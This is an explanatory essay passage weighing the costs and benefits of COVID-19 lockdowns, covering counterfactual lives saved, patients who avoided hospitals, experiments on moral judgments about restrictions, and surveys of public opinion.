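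All three studies that Robinson and colleagues examined compared social distancing with no mitigation. But many people would have stayed at home without an order, and others would have ignored one. A fair test of a lockdown therefore compares only the extra lives it saves with the extra losses it causes. Suppose voluntary caution would have saved 600,000 of the 1.24 million people saved in the Thunström model. An order could then save at most 640,000. It would also cost less than $7.2 trillion, because people who stay at home by choice also stop spending in restaurants.

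*Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* tried to infer how much nine governments valued their citizens' lives from how quickly they intervened, on the assumption that a government that delays a lockdown to protect its economy must value those lives less. But a government that values lives highly may also delay if it expects few deaths. As in surveys about mass shootings, a mistaken belief about the number of deaths can look like a judgment about how much each death matters.

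### Patients who avoided hospitals

Emergency departments saw markedly fewer patients with heart attacks and strokes in spring 2020. Some probably stayed away because they feared infection, which could be the more dangerous choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a man has chest pain with a 1 in 10 chance of being a heart attack, and that going without treatment would raise his chance of dying from a heart attack by 10 percentage points. Staying at home then adds a 1 in 100 risk of death. If he has a 1 in 50 chance of catching the virus in hospital and a 1 in 100 chance of dying if he catches it, going there adds a risk of 1 in 5,000, one-fiftieth of the risk of staying at home.

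Avoiding hospitals for fear of COVID-19 resembles driving to avoid flying after September 11, since people accept a larger familiar risk to escape a smaller frightening one. But people had other reasons to stay away. Officials were asking them to stay at home and leave hospital beds free for COVID-19 patients, so some people with chest pain may have thought they were being considerate. Hospitals also postponed operations and screening appointments, so some patients had no choice.

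The effect of delayed care is harder to detect than a fall in emergency visits. A cancer screening missed in 2020 may lead to a death years later, and doctors may never connect the two. Some of the drop in visits for heart attacks could also be due to fewer heart attacks, if people were under less strain or caught fewer other infections.

Deaths from missed treatment should count against restrictions only if the restrictions caused them. Some patients would have avoided hospitals even without a lockdown because they feared the virus. An uncontrolled epidemic might also have filled the hospitals and left heart patients without beds. In 2025 researchers were still collecting evidence on these harms for a systematic review, *The unintended health effects of US Covid 19 Lockdowns*.

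The early cost-benefit studies measured costs as lost economic output and left out deaths caused by the restrictions. In Thunström and colleagues' model, social distancing had a net benefit of $5.2 trillion at a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Restrictions would have had to cause about 520,000 additional deaths to cancel that benefit. If every year of life had the same value, however, the policy's costs would have exceeded its benefits even without counting those deaths.

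### Moral judgments about restrictions

*Moralization of Covid-19 health response* (Graso, Chen and Reynolds, 2020) tested whether people judged the same harm differently when it resulted from fighting the virus. American participants found public shaming, deaths and illnesses, and police abuse of power more acceptable when they resulted from efforts to control COVID-19 than when they resulted from efforts to protect the economy or reduce traffic deaths.

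The University of Illinois' *Efforts to combat COVID-19 perceived as morally right* describes an experiment in which participants judged a police officer who abused his authority either to enforce COVID-19 restrictions or to stop speeding. In both versions, the officer cited and detained the same number of people to prevent the same number of deaths. Participants wanted to punish him significantly more when he was trying to stop speeding.

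New Zealanders each evaluated one of two versions of a research proposal. One was for a study of whether trying to eliminate the virus might cause more suffering than it prevented, and the other was for a study of whether abandoning elimination might. Both versions gave the same amount of information about methods, but participants thought the proposal to study the possible harms of elimination was of lower quality.

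Moral outrage seemed to explain much of the difference in both countries. The difference was larger among people who were more worried about catching the virus and among people with more liberal views. The political pattern could reverse, with conservatives more outraged than liberals when a scientist challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open. Liberals and conservatives apparently each excused the costs of the policy they preferred.

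The experiments do not prove that people gave COVID-19 deaths more weight than traffic deaths. Participants could believe that strict enforcement was more urgent against a growing epidemic than against speeding, even if they read about equal numbers of deaths. New Zealand had also been unusually successful at keeping the virus out, so its people had some reason to question the value of a study that cast doubt on the policy, though not to think its methods were worse.

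A later study points the other way. According to the University of Michigan's *Americans prioritized preventing lockdown harms over COVID-19 deaths* (2025), the psychologist Terri Conley asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine that they were in charge of public health and had to choose which of two bad outcomes to prevent.

| Alternative to preventing COVID-19 deaths | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|
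| Preventing child abuse | 75% |
| Preventing domestic violence | 66% |
| Preventing deaths from economic decline | 55% |
| Preventing all three | 90% |

The 55 percent result is the most relevant here because it came from a question that compared deaths with deaths. It suggests that the public was almost evenly divided between preventing deaths from the virus and preventing deaths from an economic slump. The larger majorities came from questions that compared deaths with other kinds of harm, and a forced choice can make a slight preference look strong. A person might choose preventing child abuse over preventing COVID-19 deaths when the question gives no numbers, but choose differently if the policy would spare 100 children and let 10,000 patients die.

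The two studies' findings can both be right. Conley's participants had to directly consider the harm that lockdowns might cause, while Graso and colleagues' participants judged harm from a policy whose purpose they might support. People may accept harm they see as a side effect of saving lives but object to the same harm when it is weighed against those lives on equal terms.

### Whether the response was too strong or too weak

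Americans still disagree about the COVID-19 restrictions. In the survey by Tyson and colleagues, 44 percent said the restrictions in their area had been about right, 38 percent said there should have been fewer, and 18 percent said there should have been more. Sixty-two percent of Republicans thought there should have been fewer, compared with 15 percent of Democrats, while about a quarter of Democrats thought there should have been more.

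Respondents also disagreed about whether the media had exaggerated the risks. Fifty-four percent said it had, at least slightly, including eight in ten Republicans and three in ten Democrats. Another two in ten Democrats said the media had not taken the risks seriously enough. Respondents were answering from memory, and most people had already taken sides, so the answers cannot show whether the coverage was accurate at the time.

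Boston Review's *How did we fare on COVID-19* asks whether officials were truthful, weighed competing values adequately, and carried out a good review afterwards. It answers "No, No, and No", and especially criticizes how little attention officials paid to the harm done by closing schools, businesses and places of worship. This criticism of how officials made decisions can be right even if some of the decisions were good. For example, a government may impose a lockdown that saves many lives without estimating how much harm it will do, or to whom.

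Fan and colleagues are more favourable to restrictions. They found that party differences in behaviours such as social distancing and mask-wearing were smaller when rules required them. Better information had not closed the gaps, even among people at high risk, so they argue that universal rules help protect vulnerable people. Their study measured precautions but not all the drawbacks of the rules, so it does not show which rules were worth having.

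The answer may also differ between rich and poor countries. Singapore Management University describes research that found that in lower- and middle-income countries, lockdowns that protect old people from infection can lead to deaths among younger people through economic damage. Poor countries have fewer old people to protect, and a family with no savings can go hungry when a parent cannot work. A policy that saves lives overall in the United States could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents in a poorer country, even if both governments count every death equally.

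Calling a government's whole response to COVID-19 "too strong" or "too weak" can also hide changes over time. Suppose infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during one. A government that waits an extra week starts its lockdown with five times as many infections and needs nearly five more weeks to reach the same level. The same government could have acted too late in March 2020 and still kept schools closed too long the following year.
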